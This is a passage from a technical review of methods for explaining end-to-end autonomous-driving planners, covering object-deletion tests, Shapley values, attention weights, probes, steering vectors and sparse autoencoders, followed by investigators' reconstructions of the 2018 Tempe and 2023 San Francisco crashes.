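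The models forecast the path of the recording car itself, which is close to planning by imitation. Each model produced six possible paths, and the error was the average distance between the true path and the nearest of the six. Roelofs and colleagues deleted various groups of road users and measured how much the error changed, counting a rise and a fall alike. These are averages across all models:

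| Road users deleted | Average change in error (m) |
|---|---|
| All relevant ones | 0.145 |
| All irrelevant ones | 0.131 |
| Irrelevant ones, as many as there were relevant ones | 0.051 |
| All stationary ones | 0.089 |

Deleting every irrelevant road user changed the error almost as much as deleting every relevant one. Depending on the model, the change was 25% to 38% of the original error. The error changed little in most scenes, but in some it changed by more than a metre, and occasionally by as much as eight metres. Comparing average errors would have hidden most of this, because decreases in 43% of the scenes offset increases in others. For one model, MultiPath++, the average error rose only from 0.376 to 0.395 metres.

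The third row gives a fairer comparison because equal numbers of relevant and irrelevant road users were deleted. Deleting the relevant ones changed the error nearly three times as much, so the models did distinguish between the two groups to some extent. The row also provides a control. If deleting any small group of vehicles shifts the error by about 0.05 metres, a shift of that size is weak evidence that a particular vehicle was important.

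Roelofs and colleagues suggest that irrelevant vehicles affect the forecasts because the models may have picked up accidental patterns in the training data, such as the number of cars in a distant car park. The models may also use other vehicles to infer where the road goes, even though they receive a detailed map. In some scenes, deleting the irrelevant vehicles led to forecasts that broke the rules of the road layout.

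The edited scenes may also be unlike anything in the training data. Deleting nearly every vehicle from a busy junction produces a scene that rarely occurs. The remaining vehicles can also behave oddly, since a driver in the recording still brakes for a car that has been deleted. The model's forecast may then change because the scene is strange, even if the model never relied on the deleted vehicles in ordinary traffic.

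Retraining gives some support to this explanation. When Roelofs and colleagues randomly deleted stationary road users during training, one model's average change in error fell from 0.226 to 0.183 metres, and its forecasts became more accurate. But the result doesn't show whether this training worked by making sparse scenes familiar or by teaching the model to rely less on parked cars.

*What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that a planner trained by imitation drove worse when software randomly deleted surrounding vehicles from 10,000 simulated scenes. The paper argues that fewer vehicles should make driving easier, so the planner must have relied on their presence for bad reasons. That may be true, but the planner could also have driven worse because the roads were unusually empty compared with those in its training data.

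An explanation of a plan has to include the objects that affected it, even those that shouldn't have. If deleting a distant parked car makes the planner brake later, an explanation that omits the car is inaccurate, even if no sensible driver would care about the car. An engineer who wants to remove bad influences also needs to know whether an object's effect is justified, which the size of the effect doesn't show. *Physics-Grounded Causal Auditing of End-to-End Driving Planners* (2026) found that hiding objects according to their influence made plans more stable only by also hiding objects that the planner needed to consider.

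### Objects that a driver would watch

People also use "important" in a broader sense than a deletion test measures. A driver watches the car in the next lane because it might swerve, even if it has no effect on what the driver is doing now. Gupta, Biswas and colleagues (2023) collected judgements of this kind in *Object Importance Estimation using Counterfactual Reasoning for Intelligent Driving*. They showed 409 short CARLA videos to 188 licensed drivers, who marked the vehicles and pedestrians they would watch if they took over the ego vehicle at the end of the video.

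The researchers then tried to predict these judgements with LAV, an existing planner that uses LiDAR. For each vehicle, they deleted the laser points inside its box and measured how far LAV's 20 planned positions moved. They also asked what would happen if the vehicle suddenly stopped, sped up or changed lanes, and scored the vehicle higher if this would soon bring it too close to the ego vehicle.

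| Method | Agreement with drivers (average precision, out of 1) |
|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.466 |
| Closeness to the ego vehicle | 0.630 |
| Sudden changes in motion | 0.621 |
| Deletion and sudden changes combined | 0.710 |

Deletion did worse than ranking objects by distance. The drivers were also marking objects that might matter later, so this result doesn't show that deletion measured relevance badly. The test for sudden changes is closer to what the drivers were asked, but it provides little evidence about LAV's decision because it alters the predicted paths and checks for near-collisions without rerunning the planner on the altered scene. A display that highlighted vehicles by the combined score might help a passenger see what to watch but give the wrong reason for the car's braking.

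Gupta and colleagues also show a scene in which deleting a truck made LAV plan to slow down. The truck gets a high relevance score because deleting it changed the plan a lot, but the explanation "it slowed for the truck" would be backwards. They treat the scene as a planner error, but it is also a reason to report the direction of a change along with its size.

### Editing and masking camera images

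Camera planners take images as input rather than a list of objects, so researchers can remove an object by painting it out of the image. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) does this with pedestrians in real recordings, then runs a detector on each edited image to verify the removal. This check is sensible because a faint outline left by the editing software could still influence the plan. The paper compares six published driving models on the same edits.

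Removing objects can also test the written reasons that some vision-language-action models give. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) removes the object the model named as its reason, leaves the car's recent motion history unchanged, and has the model generate a new reason and trajectory. If the model originally wrote that it was stopping for a pedestrian, and after she is removed it gives a different reason but stops in the same place, the pedestrian probably did not determine the plan. However, another cause that was already present, such as a red light, could have made the car stop once she was removed.

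These edits test an object that someone has already chosen. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Attribution Predict Risk?*, search all the images for the regions that a plan depends on. Their software divides the six camera images into small patches of similar colour. It then scores a set of patches S in two ways:

sufficiency(S) = −‖plan from S alone − original plan‖

necessity(S) = ‖plan without S − original plan‖

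In each case, the software fills the hidden patches with a fixed value and runs the planner again. Suppose S covers the car ahead. The plan is 0.5 metres from the original when only those patches are visible, and 4 metres away when only they are hidden. If both scores have equal weight, the total is −0.5 + 4 = 3.5. A set of patches covering the sky might get −6 + 0.1 = −5.9, because the planner can't drive from the sky alone and hiding the sky barely changes the plan.

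Using both scores helps correct the errors of each. Hiding a large area may disturb the network whatever the area contains, producing a high necessity score. Such an area should score low on sufficiency, because the network can't reproduce the plan from it alone.

The search starts with no patches and repeatedly adds the one that raises the total score most. Each patch's credit is the size of the increase it produced. Every trial requires another run of the planner, so the software first ranks groups of neighbouring patches and then ranks the patches within each group. This shortcut cuts the time to explain a single UniAD plan from 106 minutes to about 21.

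The shortcut loses little accuracy on UniAD. One test hides the highest-ranked patches first and measures how much of the original plan remains, so a lower score means the ranking better identifies the patches the plan depends on. The shortcut scored 0.154 and the full search 0.153. RISE, an older method that hides patches at random, scored 0.340.

Yang and colleagues then asked whether the maps of credit could warn of a bad plan. They reasoned that a plan relying on a few small areas might be fragile, and summarized each map with three numbers. One is its entropy:

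H = −Σ p log p

Here p is the share of the credit at each pixel, and H is low when most of the credit falls on a few pixels. The second number measures how widely the credit spreads within each image, and the third measures how unevenly it is divided among the six cameras.

The researchers calculated these numbers for UniAD and two other camera planners, BridgeAD and GenAD, on the nuScenes validation recordings. They fitted a simple statistical model on 80% of the scenes and tested it on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits. For comparison, they fitted another model using only the number and arrangement of visible objects.

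| Planner | Ranking of collisions, from credit maps | Ranking of collisions, from object layout | Correlation of credit maps with distance from human path |
|---|---|---|---|
| BridgeAD | 0.763 | 0.605 | 0.298 |
| UniAD | 0.782 | 0.552 | 0.322 |
| GenAD | 0.779 | 0.599 | 0.343 |

The ranking figures give the chance that a plan that collides gets a higher risk score than one that doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Credit maps clearly contain information about risk that a count of objects lacks. When the researchers flagged the 10% of plans with the highest predicted error, they caught about 40% of the plans actually in the worst 10%, compared with the 10% expected by chance. The tables show every correlation as positive, with any negative signs reversed, so they don't show whether the risky plans had more concentrated credit.

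Yang and colleagues caution against treating a score of about 0.77 as proof of safety. The tests were open-loop, and the method is far too slow to warn a moving car. A map can also predict risk without correctly explaining any single plan, just as a driver's age can predict accidents without explaining a particular crash.

Such maps divide all the credit for a plan among pixels, so they can't show how much of the plan came from the car's speed. For UniAD, speed had a correlation of 0.40 with the plan's distance from the human path, compared with 0.30 for the three map statistics on the full set of scenes. For the other two planners, the correlation with speed was below 0.07. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that UniAD relies on data about the car's own motion.

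An earlier approach, *OCTET* (2023), works in the opposite direction, starting with a target decision and searching for a small, meaningful edit to the scene that produces it. If a network outputs "stop", for example, the method might turn a traffic light green or move a car until the network outputs "go". A later revision of the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Autonomous Driving* (2021) explains that an older method, STEEX, could change the style of a scene but not its layout, whereas OCTET can move individual objects.

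OCTET explains a network that chooses among driving actions, which is simpler than explaining a trajectory. It also relies on a second network to draw the edited scene, which may change more than intended. But a picture of a nearly identical scene that leads to a different action is easy to understand. In a user study, OCTET's explanations helped people anticipate a model's failures and find its biases.

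### When either pedestrian would have stopped the car

Deleting a cyclist doesn't change the car's action if a red light would have stopped the car anyway. Two road users can hide each other's effect in the same way. Roelofs and colleagues give the example of two pedestrians who both block the car's path. Both get a relevance of 0, although the car stopped because of them.

Deleting two objects together can reveal causes that deleting each one separately misses. Suppose a car plans to stop in a scene with two pedestrians. If deleting either pedestrian alone leaves the plan unchanged but deleting both makes the car keep its speed, then the presence of either one was enough to make the car plan to stop.

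The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a result among its contributors, can turn such tests into a score for each object. It adds the objects to the scene one by one, in every possible order, and averages how much each changes the plan when it arrives. Let v stand for the reduction in speed with the listed pedestrians present. For pedestrian A, the value is:

φ(A) = ½ [v(A) − v(nobody)] + ½ [v(A and B) − v(B)]

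The first bracket covers the order where A comes first, and the second covers the order where B does. In the example, A's value is ½ (10 − 0) + ½ (10 − 10) = 5. B also gets 5, so the values add up to the full reduction of 10 metres per second, and neither pedestrian looks irrelevant.

A Shapley value hides something too, because the same score can come from quite different situations:

| How the two objects slow the car | Effect of deleting A | Effect of deleting B | Effect of deleting both | Shapley value of each |
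|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough to stop it | 0 | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| They stop it only together | 10 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Each causes half the reduction | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

The second row could describe two parked vans with a gap between them too narrow to drive through. If either van left, the car could continue. The Shapley values are the same as for the two pedestrians, but the separate results differ, so an engineer investigating a single event should look at the separate results first.

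A scene with 20 objects allows 20 single deletions, 190 pairs and more than a million combinations in total. PlanT takes about 11 milliseconds per plan, so it could test all the pairs in about two seconds, but testing every combination one after another would take more than three hours. Software can estimate Shapley values from a random sample of the orders in which objects are added, but UniAD's search for image regions already takes 21 minutes without this sampling.

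Another test is to keep one object and delete all the others, which takes only one extra run per object. It resembles Yang and colleagues' sufficiency score. If the car stops when only the first pedestrian is present, and also when only the second is, each was enough to make it stop. But a scene with a single road user is even emptier than the ones that disturbed the forecasting models, so a surprising result may be due more to the empty street than to the pedestrian.

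## Looking inside the network: attention weights and internal activations

Testing objects by deletion takes at least one extra run of the planner per object. A transformer-based planner already computes attention weights each time it plans, so a display could show them with almost no extra computation. If 60% of the ego vehicle's attention goes to a van, a viewer would naturally conclude that the car was reacting to the van. Researchers have also studied activations, the numbers a network computes between its inputs and its plan.

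### What an attention weight measures

An attention weight sets how much information one element of the network takes from another. Suppose the ego vehicle's query scores 1.1 against a van and 0 against both a cyclist and a parked car. Since e^1.1 is about 3 and e^0 is 1, the weights are about 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2. Suppose also that each object's information is a single number for how hard to brake: 4 for the van, 8 for the cyclist and 0 for the parked car. The network computes the weighted sum, 0.6 × 4 + 0.2 × 8 + 0.2 × 0 = 4.

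If software deletes an object, the other weights grow so that they still add up to 1:

| Scene | Weight on van | Weight on cyclist | Weight on parked car | Braking signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three present | 60% | 20% | 20% | 4 |
| Van deleted | – | 50% | 50% | 4 |
| Cyclist deleted | 75% | – | 25% | 3 |
| Parked car deleted | 75% | 25% | – | 5 |

The van has by far the highest attention weight, but deleting it doesn't change how hard the car brakes, because the van's number equals the average of the other two objects' numbers. Deleting the cyclist makes the car brake less. An object's effect depends on its weight, the information it supplies and what the network would use without it.

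Real planners repeat this step in several layers, and each layer has several attention heads with their own weights. After the first layer, the van's vector contains some information about the cyclist, so a high weight on the van in a later layer may pass on the cyclist's influence.

In driving, reading attention as an explanation goes back to Kim and Canny's *Interpretable Learning for Self-Driving Cars by Visualizing Causal Attention* (2017). According to Lusvarghi and Gozalvez's *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026), early driving networks used attention maps over the camera image to highlight regions with objects that might have influenced the car. Kim and Canny's maps often highlighted places with no objects, which is a reason to doubt that attention explains the car's actions. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez consider such places probably irrelevant to the driving, although a patch of empty road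 can still contain a lane marking.

Jain and Wallace raised a similar doubt about language models in 2019, when they found that larger attention weights don't always go with larger effects on the output. Designers of driving models still display attention weights to show what most influenced a decision. *Interpretable Decision-Making for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Mirzaie and Rosenhahn, 2025) lists three well-known examples.

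### A driver that sees only one vehicle

Renz and colleagues checked PlanT's attention weights in the same way as PlanCNN's deletions, by letting the rule-based expert drive while it could see only one vehicle. For each vehicle, they added up the attention it received, across all layers and heads, from the element that PlanT computes its plan from. The expert saw the vehicle with the highest total. The table includes the two other ways of choosing the vehicle for comparison:

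| How the visible vehicle was chosen | Expert's score (% of normal) |
|---|---|
| Nearest to the ego vehicle | 29.1 |
| Deletion, in PlanCNN | 82.8 |
| Attention, in PlanT | 96.8 |

The expert considers one vehicle at a time when deciding whether to brake, so it can drive almost normally if it sees the right one. PlanT usually gave that vehicle the highest attention weight. When merging, it gave the most weight to traffic approaching from behind. In another scene, two nearby vehicles were driving away fast, and PlanT gave the most weight to a more distant one that it would have hit without braking. In some failures, it gave the most weight to a vehicle close behind the car and missed a more important one.

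Renz and colleagues applied the two methods to different planners, so these scores don't show that attention works better than deletion. Deleting vehicles from PlanT's list would have given a direct comparison.

As with PlanCNN, the test shows whether the chosen vehicle matters for safe driving, not whether it changed the planner's own plan. Suppose PlanT gives a crossing van a high weight but drives on. The expert sees the van, brakes and scores well, so the attention weights are rated highly even though the van didn't change PlanT's plan. Now suppose PlanT stops because of a harmless parked car. Weights that correctly identified the parked car would score badly, because the expert would then see no reason to brake. PlanT also learned by imitating the expert, so its training encouraged it to learn which vehicles the expert brakes for.

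Attention weights also can't show the influence of inputs that bypass the attention layers. PlanT receives the colour of the traffic light only after its transformer has combined the boxes, so the light has no attention weight. When PlanT stops at a red light with traffic around, the attention totals still rank some vehicle first, even if no vehicle contributed to the stop.

### Attention compared with deletion

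Lusvarghi and Gozalvez made the comparison that the 2022 test left out. They generated more than 80,000 scenes in two CARLA towns, with PlanT 2.0 driving the ego vehicle. In every scene they deleted each object in turn and measured how PlanT 2.0's own plan changed. Their formula for the relevance of object o is:

R(o) = max(Δv / 2.0, ADE / 1.5)

Here Δv is the change in planned speed in metres per second, and ADE (average displacement error) is the average distance in metres between corresponding points on the paths planned with and without the object. An object counts as relevant if R is greater than 1. Suppose that deleting a cyclist raises the planned speed from 5 to 8 metres per second and moves the path by 0.3 metres on average. The two ratios are 1.5 and 0.2, so R is 1.5 and the cyclist is relevant. If the speed had risen only to 6.5, R would be 0.75 and the cyclist would be irrelevant.

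The 2.0 and 1.5 are noise floors. PlanT 2.0's plan depends slightly on the order in which the software lists the objects, although that order carries no information about the street. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez measured how much the plan changed when they changed only the order, and set each floor at the 99th percentile, so about one reordering in a hundred produced a larger change. This leaves a small gap in what a display of boxes can explain, because the planned speed could differ by 7 kilometres per hour depending on the order of the list, even if the screen showed every box correctly.

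They combined the weights from PlanT 2.0's eight layers, each with eight heads, in three ways:

- *Last* averages the heads in the final layer and ignores the other layers.
- *Sum* adds up the weights from all 64 heads, as Renz and colleagues did.
- *Rollout* multiplies weights from layer to layer. If the van's vector takes 30% of its information from the cyclist, and the plan then takes 60% from the van, 18% reaches the plan from the cyclist by that route. Rollout also allows for the information that each element keeps from the layer before.

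The software ranks objects by attention score and selects all those above the first large drop. A drop counts as large if the score falls by more than a factor of β. If the scores are 10, 9, 4 and 3 and β is 2.0, the first large drop is from 9 to 4, so the software selects two objects. If β is 1.1, the drop from 10 to 9 is large enough, so it selects only the first.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez report two measures. Recall is the share of relevant objects that attention selected, and precision is the share of selected objects that were relevant. *Last* did worst on both. *Rollout* had higher precision than *Sum* but lower recall. These are the detailed results for *Sum*, with "single-lane" meaning one lane in each direction:

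| Measure (%) | Straight road, single-lane | Straight road, multi-lane | Intersection, single-lane | Intersection, multi-lane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recall, one relevant object | 98.3 | 90.5 | 85.5 | 85.3 |
| Recall, two relevant objects | No such scenes | 48.6 | 48.1 | 47.6 |
| Precision, one object selected | 27.9 | 25.1 | 52.0 | 50.9 |
| Precision, two objects selected | 25.8 | 18.5 | 49.4 | 47.3 |

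The recall figures use β = 1.1 and the precision figures use β = 2.0, the settings at which *Sum* did best on each measure. No single setting achieved both results, so the method is less accurate in practice than the table suggests.

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez found that PlanT 2.0's attention tends to go to the object directly ahead, possibly because the model imitates an expert that sets its speed by the gap to the vehicle in front. On a single-lane straight road, that object is usually the only one that could matter, so attention rarely misses the relevant object. But attention also selects the object ahead when it is pulling away and has no effect on the plan. At one intersection, attention selected a car ahead that was already leaving the junction and missed one crossing the ego vehicle's path. A rule that always picked the vehicle directly ahead might have done nearly as well on straight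 roads, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

The recall figures of about 48% may be low partly because of the rule for cutting off the list of objects. With a β of 1.1, the software selects a second object only when its score is within about 10% of the first. If it always selected one object, recall with two relevant objects could never exceed 50%, and it would be about 48% if the selected object was nearly always relevant. Attention may have ranked the second relevant object just below the cutoff.

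The low precision is partly due to the strict definition of relevance. A cyclist whose removal raises the planned speed by 1.9 metres per second counts as irrelevant, so selecting her counts as an error. Lower noise floors would make some of these selections correct, but they would also add objects with weaker effects to the relevant group. Attention might miss many of those, so recall could fall. Scenes with no relevant object, which are probably common on quiet straight roads, also lower precision because every selection in them is wrong.

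Deleting one object at a time also misses redundant causes. If the ego vehicle is braking behind a queue, deleting the last car may barely change the planned speed, because the next car is still there. Selecting the last car then counts as an error, although a driver would name it as the reason for braking.

These problems make the exact percentages uncertain, but attention is still an unreliable explanation. In roughly one in seven intersection scenes with a single relevant object, attention missed an object whose removal changed the plan by more than the noise floor, and a passenger looking at the weights couldn't tell which scenes those were.

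### Replacing what the planner attends to

Attention did better in a planner with a different structure. *VLG-Drive* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) combines two pretrained networks, one that relates images to text and one that estimates the three-dimensional shape of a scene. It keeps both fixed and trains a small planner on their features. The features form a grid of 17 by 30 cells for each of three cameras. Eight planning queries, one for each half-second of the trajectory, attend to the 1,530 cells and to 54 other vectors that describe the whole scene.

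The grid makes up 96.6% of everything the queries can attend to and receives 99.94% of their attention, so this total is less informative than how the attention is divided within the grid. The cells along the recorded driving path make up 2.19% of the grid and receive 12.89% of the attention. When the navigation command is to turn left, 36.9% of the attention goes to the front-left camera and 23.6% to the front-right. For a right turn, 15.1% goes to the front-left and 32.8% to the front-right.

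To test whether the plan relied on these cells, Zhang and colleagues replaced the features of selected cells with the average for the same camera and ran the planner again:

| Cells replaced | Average shift in the planned positions (m) |
|---|---|
| 5% with the most attention | 0.717 |
| Random 5% | 0.066 |
| 5% with the least attention | 0.0009 |
| Cells along the driving path | 0.414 |
| Random cells, as many as along the path | 0.043 |

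Replacing the most-attended cells moved the plan about 11 times as far as replacing random ones. Replacing the least-attended cells was almost certain to have little effect, because the planner multiplies their features by weights near zero. But replacing the most-attended cells could also have had little effect, as with the van in the worked example, so the large change is evidence that these weights track what the plan depends on.

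One reason for the better result may be that VLG-Drive's queries attend to the same fixed grid in all three layers of the planner. In PlanT 2.0, every layer mixes the objects' vectors with one another, so an attention weight is harder to trace to one object. The tests also differed. Zhang and colleagues replaced about 77 cells at once and compared the most-attended cells with the least-attended ones, while Lusvarghi and Gozalvez tested whether attention could pick out individual objects.

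The evidence from VLG-Drive is also thin because the test set has 12 scenes. These cover four commands, with three scenes per command, one each with a small, medium and large error.

A cell can also contain information from elsewhere in the image, because the two pretrained networks pass information between different parts of the image before the planner attends to the cells. For example, a cell on the road ahead may contain information about a pedestrian at the kerb. VLG-Drive produces no detections, so a person can see where the planner attended but not what information it found there.

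Mirzaie and Rosenhahn try to train a network so that its internal feature maps are easier to interpret. They add a loss that trains different feature maps to respond to different parts of the camera image, then use the maps to explain which regions contributed to the steering, throttle and braking. Among other things, they measure how well the highlighted regions overlap with labelled objects. Good overlap makes the maps easier to read, but it doesn't show that the highlighted objects changed the car's actions.

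### Finding information with a probe

Activations can show what information a network has available. Researchers often search them with a linear probe, a simple classifier that they train on the activations without changing the network itself. For activations h, the probe computes a score for each possible answer and picks the highest:

answer = arg max (W h + b)

Training sets the values of W and b. If a probe can predict from h whether a vehicle is moving fast or slowly, the network's activations contain that information in an accessible form.

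Taş and Wagner (2024), in *Words in Motion*, trained probes on three networks that forecast the motion of road users. They divided speed, acceleration, direction and type of road user into a few classes each. On Waymo's recordings, a probe on one of the networks identified the speed class correctly in 94.5% of cases.

This accuracy is not very surprising, because the networks receive each road user's past speed as an input, and early activations would probably still contain it. A probe is more informative when it detects something the network had to compute from its inputs, such as whether a van is about to pull out.

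An accurate probe shows that the network's activations contain the information it decodes, but not that the planner uses that information. The same is true of the accurate bounding boxes from the 2019 neural motion planner.

### Pushing the activations in one direction

To find out whether a network uses some information, researchers can alter it and see what happens. Taş and Wagner collected activations for road users with opposite properties, such as high and low speed, and subtracted one from the other. The main direction of these differences is a control vector v, which they add to the activations while the network is running:

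h′ = h + τ v

The number τ sets the strength and direction of the push. With the best version of the speed vector, a τ of −50 cut the forecast speed by about 50%. The forecasts generally remained physically possible.

Taş and Wagner also used this to correct a mismatch in the data. They altered the recordings so that everyone moved at about half their real speed from the start of the forecast period. The closest of a network's six forecasts was off by 3.27 metres on average. Adding the speed vector with a τ of −50 reduced the error to 1.17 metres without retraining.

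These experiments go further than a probe because changing the activations along the speed vector changed the forecast. It is less clear what that vector represents. Taş and Wagner made another vector for the change from pedestrian to vehicle, and it lay only 10.9 degrees from the speed vector (0 degrees would mean the same direction, and 90 degrees would mean unrelated ones). This makes sense because vehicles usually move faster than pedestrians, but it means that pushing the activations towards "faster" also pushes them towards "vehicle", and the experiment can't tell which of the two changed the forecast. In one scene, raising the speed of a vehicle before a right turn also changed its predicted route.

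A large push may also create activations that never occur in ordinary driving. If such a push makes the network forecast that a car will stop, that doesn't show why the network forecast a stop in an unaltered scene. These networks forecast motion but don't choose a trajectory for a self-driving car, so the results aren't evidence about a planner, though the same method could be used to study one.

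### Sparse autoencoders in planners

In many networks, a single activation responds to several unrelated things, for example to cyclists and to wet roads. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to separate them. It rewrites the activations x as a combination of learned directions D:

x ≈ D z

Most of the numbers in z are zero in any one scene. Researchers hope that each number, called a feature, stands for one thing a person can recognize. They usually name a feature by looking at the scenes in which it is most active.

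*Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* applied the method to a planner that receives one front camera, the car's past motion and a route intent (left, right or straight). Software grouped features that tended to be active together, without using labels. The four main groups matched the route intent in 98.3% of scenes, and two of them separated slow driving from fast. But as with the speed probe, the route intent and the car's past motion are both inputs, and the planner builds its query from them before it uses the image. The groups show that the features are orderly, but they are little evidence of how the planner represents the street.

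Another experiment in the paper combined 9,000 images with different route intents and past motions to measure how much of the variation in the features came from each input. The image accounted for 14.3% on its own and another 18.5% in combination with the other inputs, leaving about two-thirds for the route intent and past motion. The exact shares depend on which combinations are used, and some of them are unnatural, such as a left turn where there is no road to the left. Even so, the result fits the open-loop tests in which planners relied heavily on the car's own motion.

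The researchers also edited the images, for instance by changing the state of a traffic light, while keeping the other inputs the same. Certain features responded consistently to traffic lights and stop signs. Strengthening or weakening individual features produced steady changes in the planned braking, curvature and sideways position.

*Driving the Wrong Way* studied GTRS and iPad, two planners that score many candidate trajectories. GTRS predicts separate scores for criteria such as avoiding collisions, staying on the road, obeying traffic lights and making progress. A person could read these scores as an itemized explanation, much like P3's costs, except that the network learns to predict each score directly.

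The paper distinguishes between a feature that is active and one that the planner uses. In one scene, a feature that responds to yellow markings at left turns was highly active, suggesting that a left turn was possible. But the planner went straight, and the feature counted against that choice. A list of the most active features would have ranked this one near the top without showing that it favored a different trajectory.

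To measure how much the network uses each feature, the researchers replaced one feature at a time with its average value and recorded how much each score changed. A group of features that respond to a car ahead affected every score. For trajectories that would hit the car ahead, these features had a much stronger effect on the collision scores, as they should. But one of them also affected the traffic-light score. The paper's explanation is that a close car in front often means a queue at a junction, so the network learned to treat the car as a sign of a traffic light.

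If so, the label on an itemized score can be misleading. GTRS might give a trajectory a low traffic-light score partly because of the car in front, and a person reading the breakdown would look for a red light. Alternatively, the feature may be misnamed. The researchers named it after the scenes that activated it most, and if many of those scenes were queues at junctions, it may respond partly to the junction or the light itself, which would make its effect on the traffic-light score reasonable. Showing the planner a close car on an otherwise empty road with no junction would help decide between these explanations.

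The method can also reveal inputs that a planner ignores. Removing iPad's rear camera left the features unchanged, and the researchers found no sign that the camera affected the predictions. This is unusually clear evidence that the camera made no difference, at least in the recordings they used.

However, a sparse autoencoder doesn't capture everything that affects the plan. The researchers tested how well GTRS drove when it had to plan from activations reconstructed by their autoencoders. With a 64-feature autoencoder, which preserved 96.5% of the variation in the activations, GTRS scored 0.485 out of 1. With a 128-feature autoencoder, which preserved 98.1%, it scored only 0.418. The little that an autoencoder loses can evidently matter for driving, so a list of its features is an incomplete explanation even when the reconstruction is nearly perfect.

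### From a red light to the brakes

Suppose an image edit shows that a feature becomes active when a light turns red, and another experiment shows that raising the feature makes the car brake. It is tempting to conclude that the car brakes at red lights because of this feature. But the light may also affect the plan in other ways, and the feature's share of the braking could be small. To measure that share, researchers can show the planner the red light while holding the feature at the value it had when the light was green. An invented example shows what this adds:

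| Light in the image | Feature | Planned speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Green | 0, as computed | 10 |
| Red | 5, as computed | 0 |
| Green | Raised to 5 | 2 |
| Red | Held at 0 | 1 |

The last row shows that the car would have slowed almost as much without the feature, so something else in the network also responds to the light. The first three rows alone seem to show that the feature stops the car. If the planned speed in the last row had been 9, the feature would have been responsible for nearly all the braking.

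Researchers could test a detection box in a similar way. In a planner that stores each road user in a query, they could look for a small change to the cyclist's query that makes the decoder draw her box two metres further away. They would then check whether the plan changes as it does when she really is two metres further away. A network can store her position more than once, so the decoder and the planner may rely on different copies. If the box moved but the plan stayed the same, the displayed position would be accurate in ordinary driving but have no effect on braking.

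## What vehicles on the road and crash investigations reveal

Outsiders seldom experiment on the software in a company's cars, but after a serious crash, investigators sometimes obtain the data the vehicle recorded. Published investigations of a 2018 crash in Arizona and a 2023 crash in San Francisco describe, moment by moment, what each car detected and what it then did.

### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. A human operator sat at the wheel, but the software was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency, reconstructed the last seconds in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019):

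| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | Continued at 71 km/h |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary | No change |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | No change |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | No change |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating | Planned to slow for a turn ahead |
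| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary | No response to her |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | No response to her |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Could no longer steer around her; held back braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounded an alert and planned to slow gradually |

The software never labelled the woman a pedestrian. It predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow that lane, and it treated an "other" object as stationary. It could improve these predictions by using the object's earlier positions, but it ignored those positions whenever the label changed. Her label changed repeatedly as she walked towards the car's lane, and each time the software treated her as a new object.

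Even when the label had lasted long enough for the software to use some history, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds, the software predicted that she would travel along the next lane. The right label might not have been enough either, because the software assigned no goal to pedestrians away from crosswalks, although it could sometimes predict that they would cross if it tracked them continuously.

These wrong predictions explain the crash only if a correct one would have made the car brake in time, and simple arithmetic suggests it could have. The car was about 50 metres from the point of impact 2.6 seconds before the crash, travelling at 20 metres per second. Uber limited automatic braking to 7 metres per second squared and limited how quickly it could build up. Within those limits, the car would have needed about 42 metres to stop (26 while the braking built up and 16 at full strength), ignoring any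 delay in the brakes.

The object records don't explain why the software didn't brake hard in the last 1.2 seconds, and a screen showing a bicycle ahead wouldn't have explained it either. By then the software had correctly predicted that the "bicycle" was in the car's path. But when avoiding a collision required more braking than Uber's limits allowed, the software delayed braking for one second to check the hazard or let the operator take over. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the permitted braking still couldn't prevent the collision after the delay, the software slowed the car only gradually.

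The car was already slowing down for a right turn at the next junction on its route. A passenger who saw a bicycle on a screen and felt the car slow would have wrongly concluded that it was slowing for the bicycle.

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It also criticized Uber's safety culture. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when a collision is unavoidable.

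### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a Nissan with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a company mostly owned by General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath. Cruise (2024) filed the resulting investigation report with a Californian regulator. It includes a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy, which gives these times relative to the Cruise car's impact:

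| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −38.3 | The car detects the pedestrian and labels her correctly |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; last moment at which braking could have avoided contact |
| −0.3 | The car labels her correctly for the last time |
| −0.25 | The car starts to brake and steer because it detects occupied space ahead |
| 0 | The car hits her at 30 km/h and wrongly registers a side collision |
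| 1.8 | The car stops briefly, then starts moving again |
| 5.8 | Uneven wheel rotation puts the car into a fault state |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, having dragged her about six metres |

The car had predicted paths for both the Nissan and the pedestrian and checked them against its own plan, but it had not accounted for a possible collision between the two. When it finally braked, it was responding to occupied space and no longer had an accurate track of the pedestrian, so a display of labelled objects might have shown no reason to brake.

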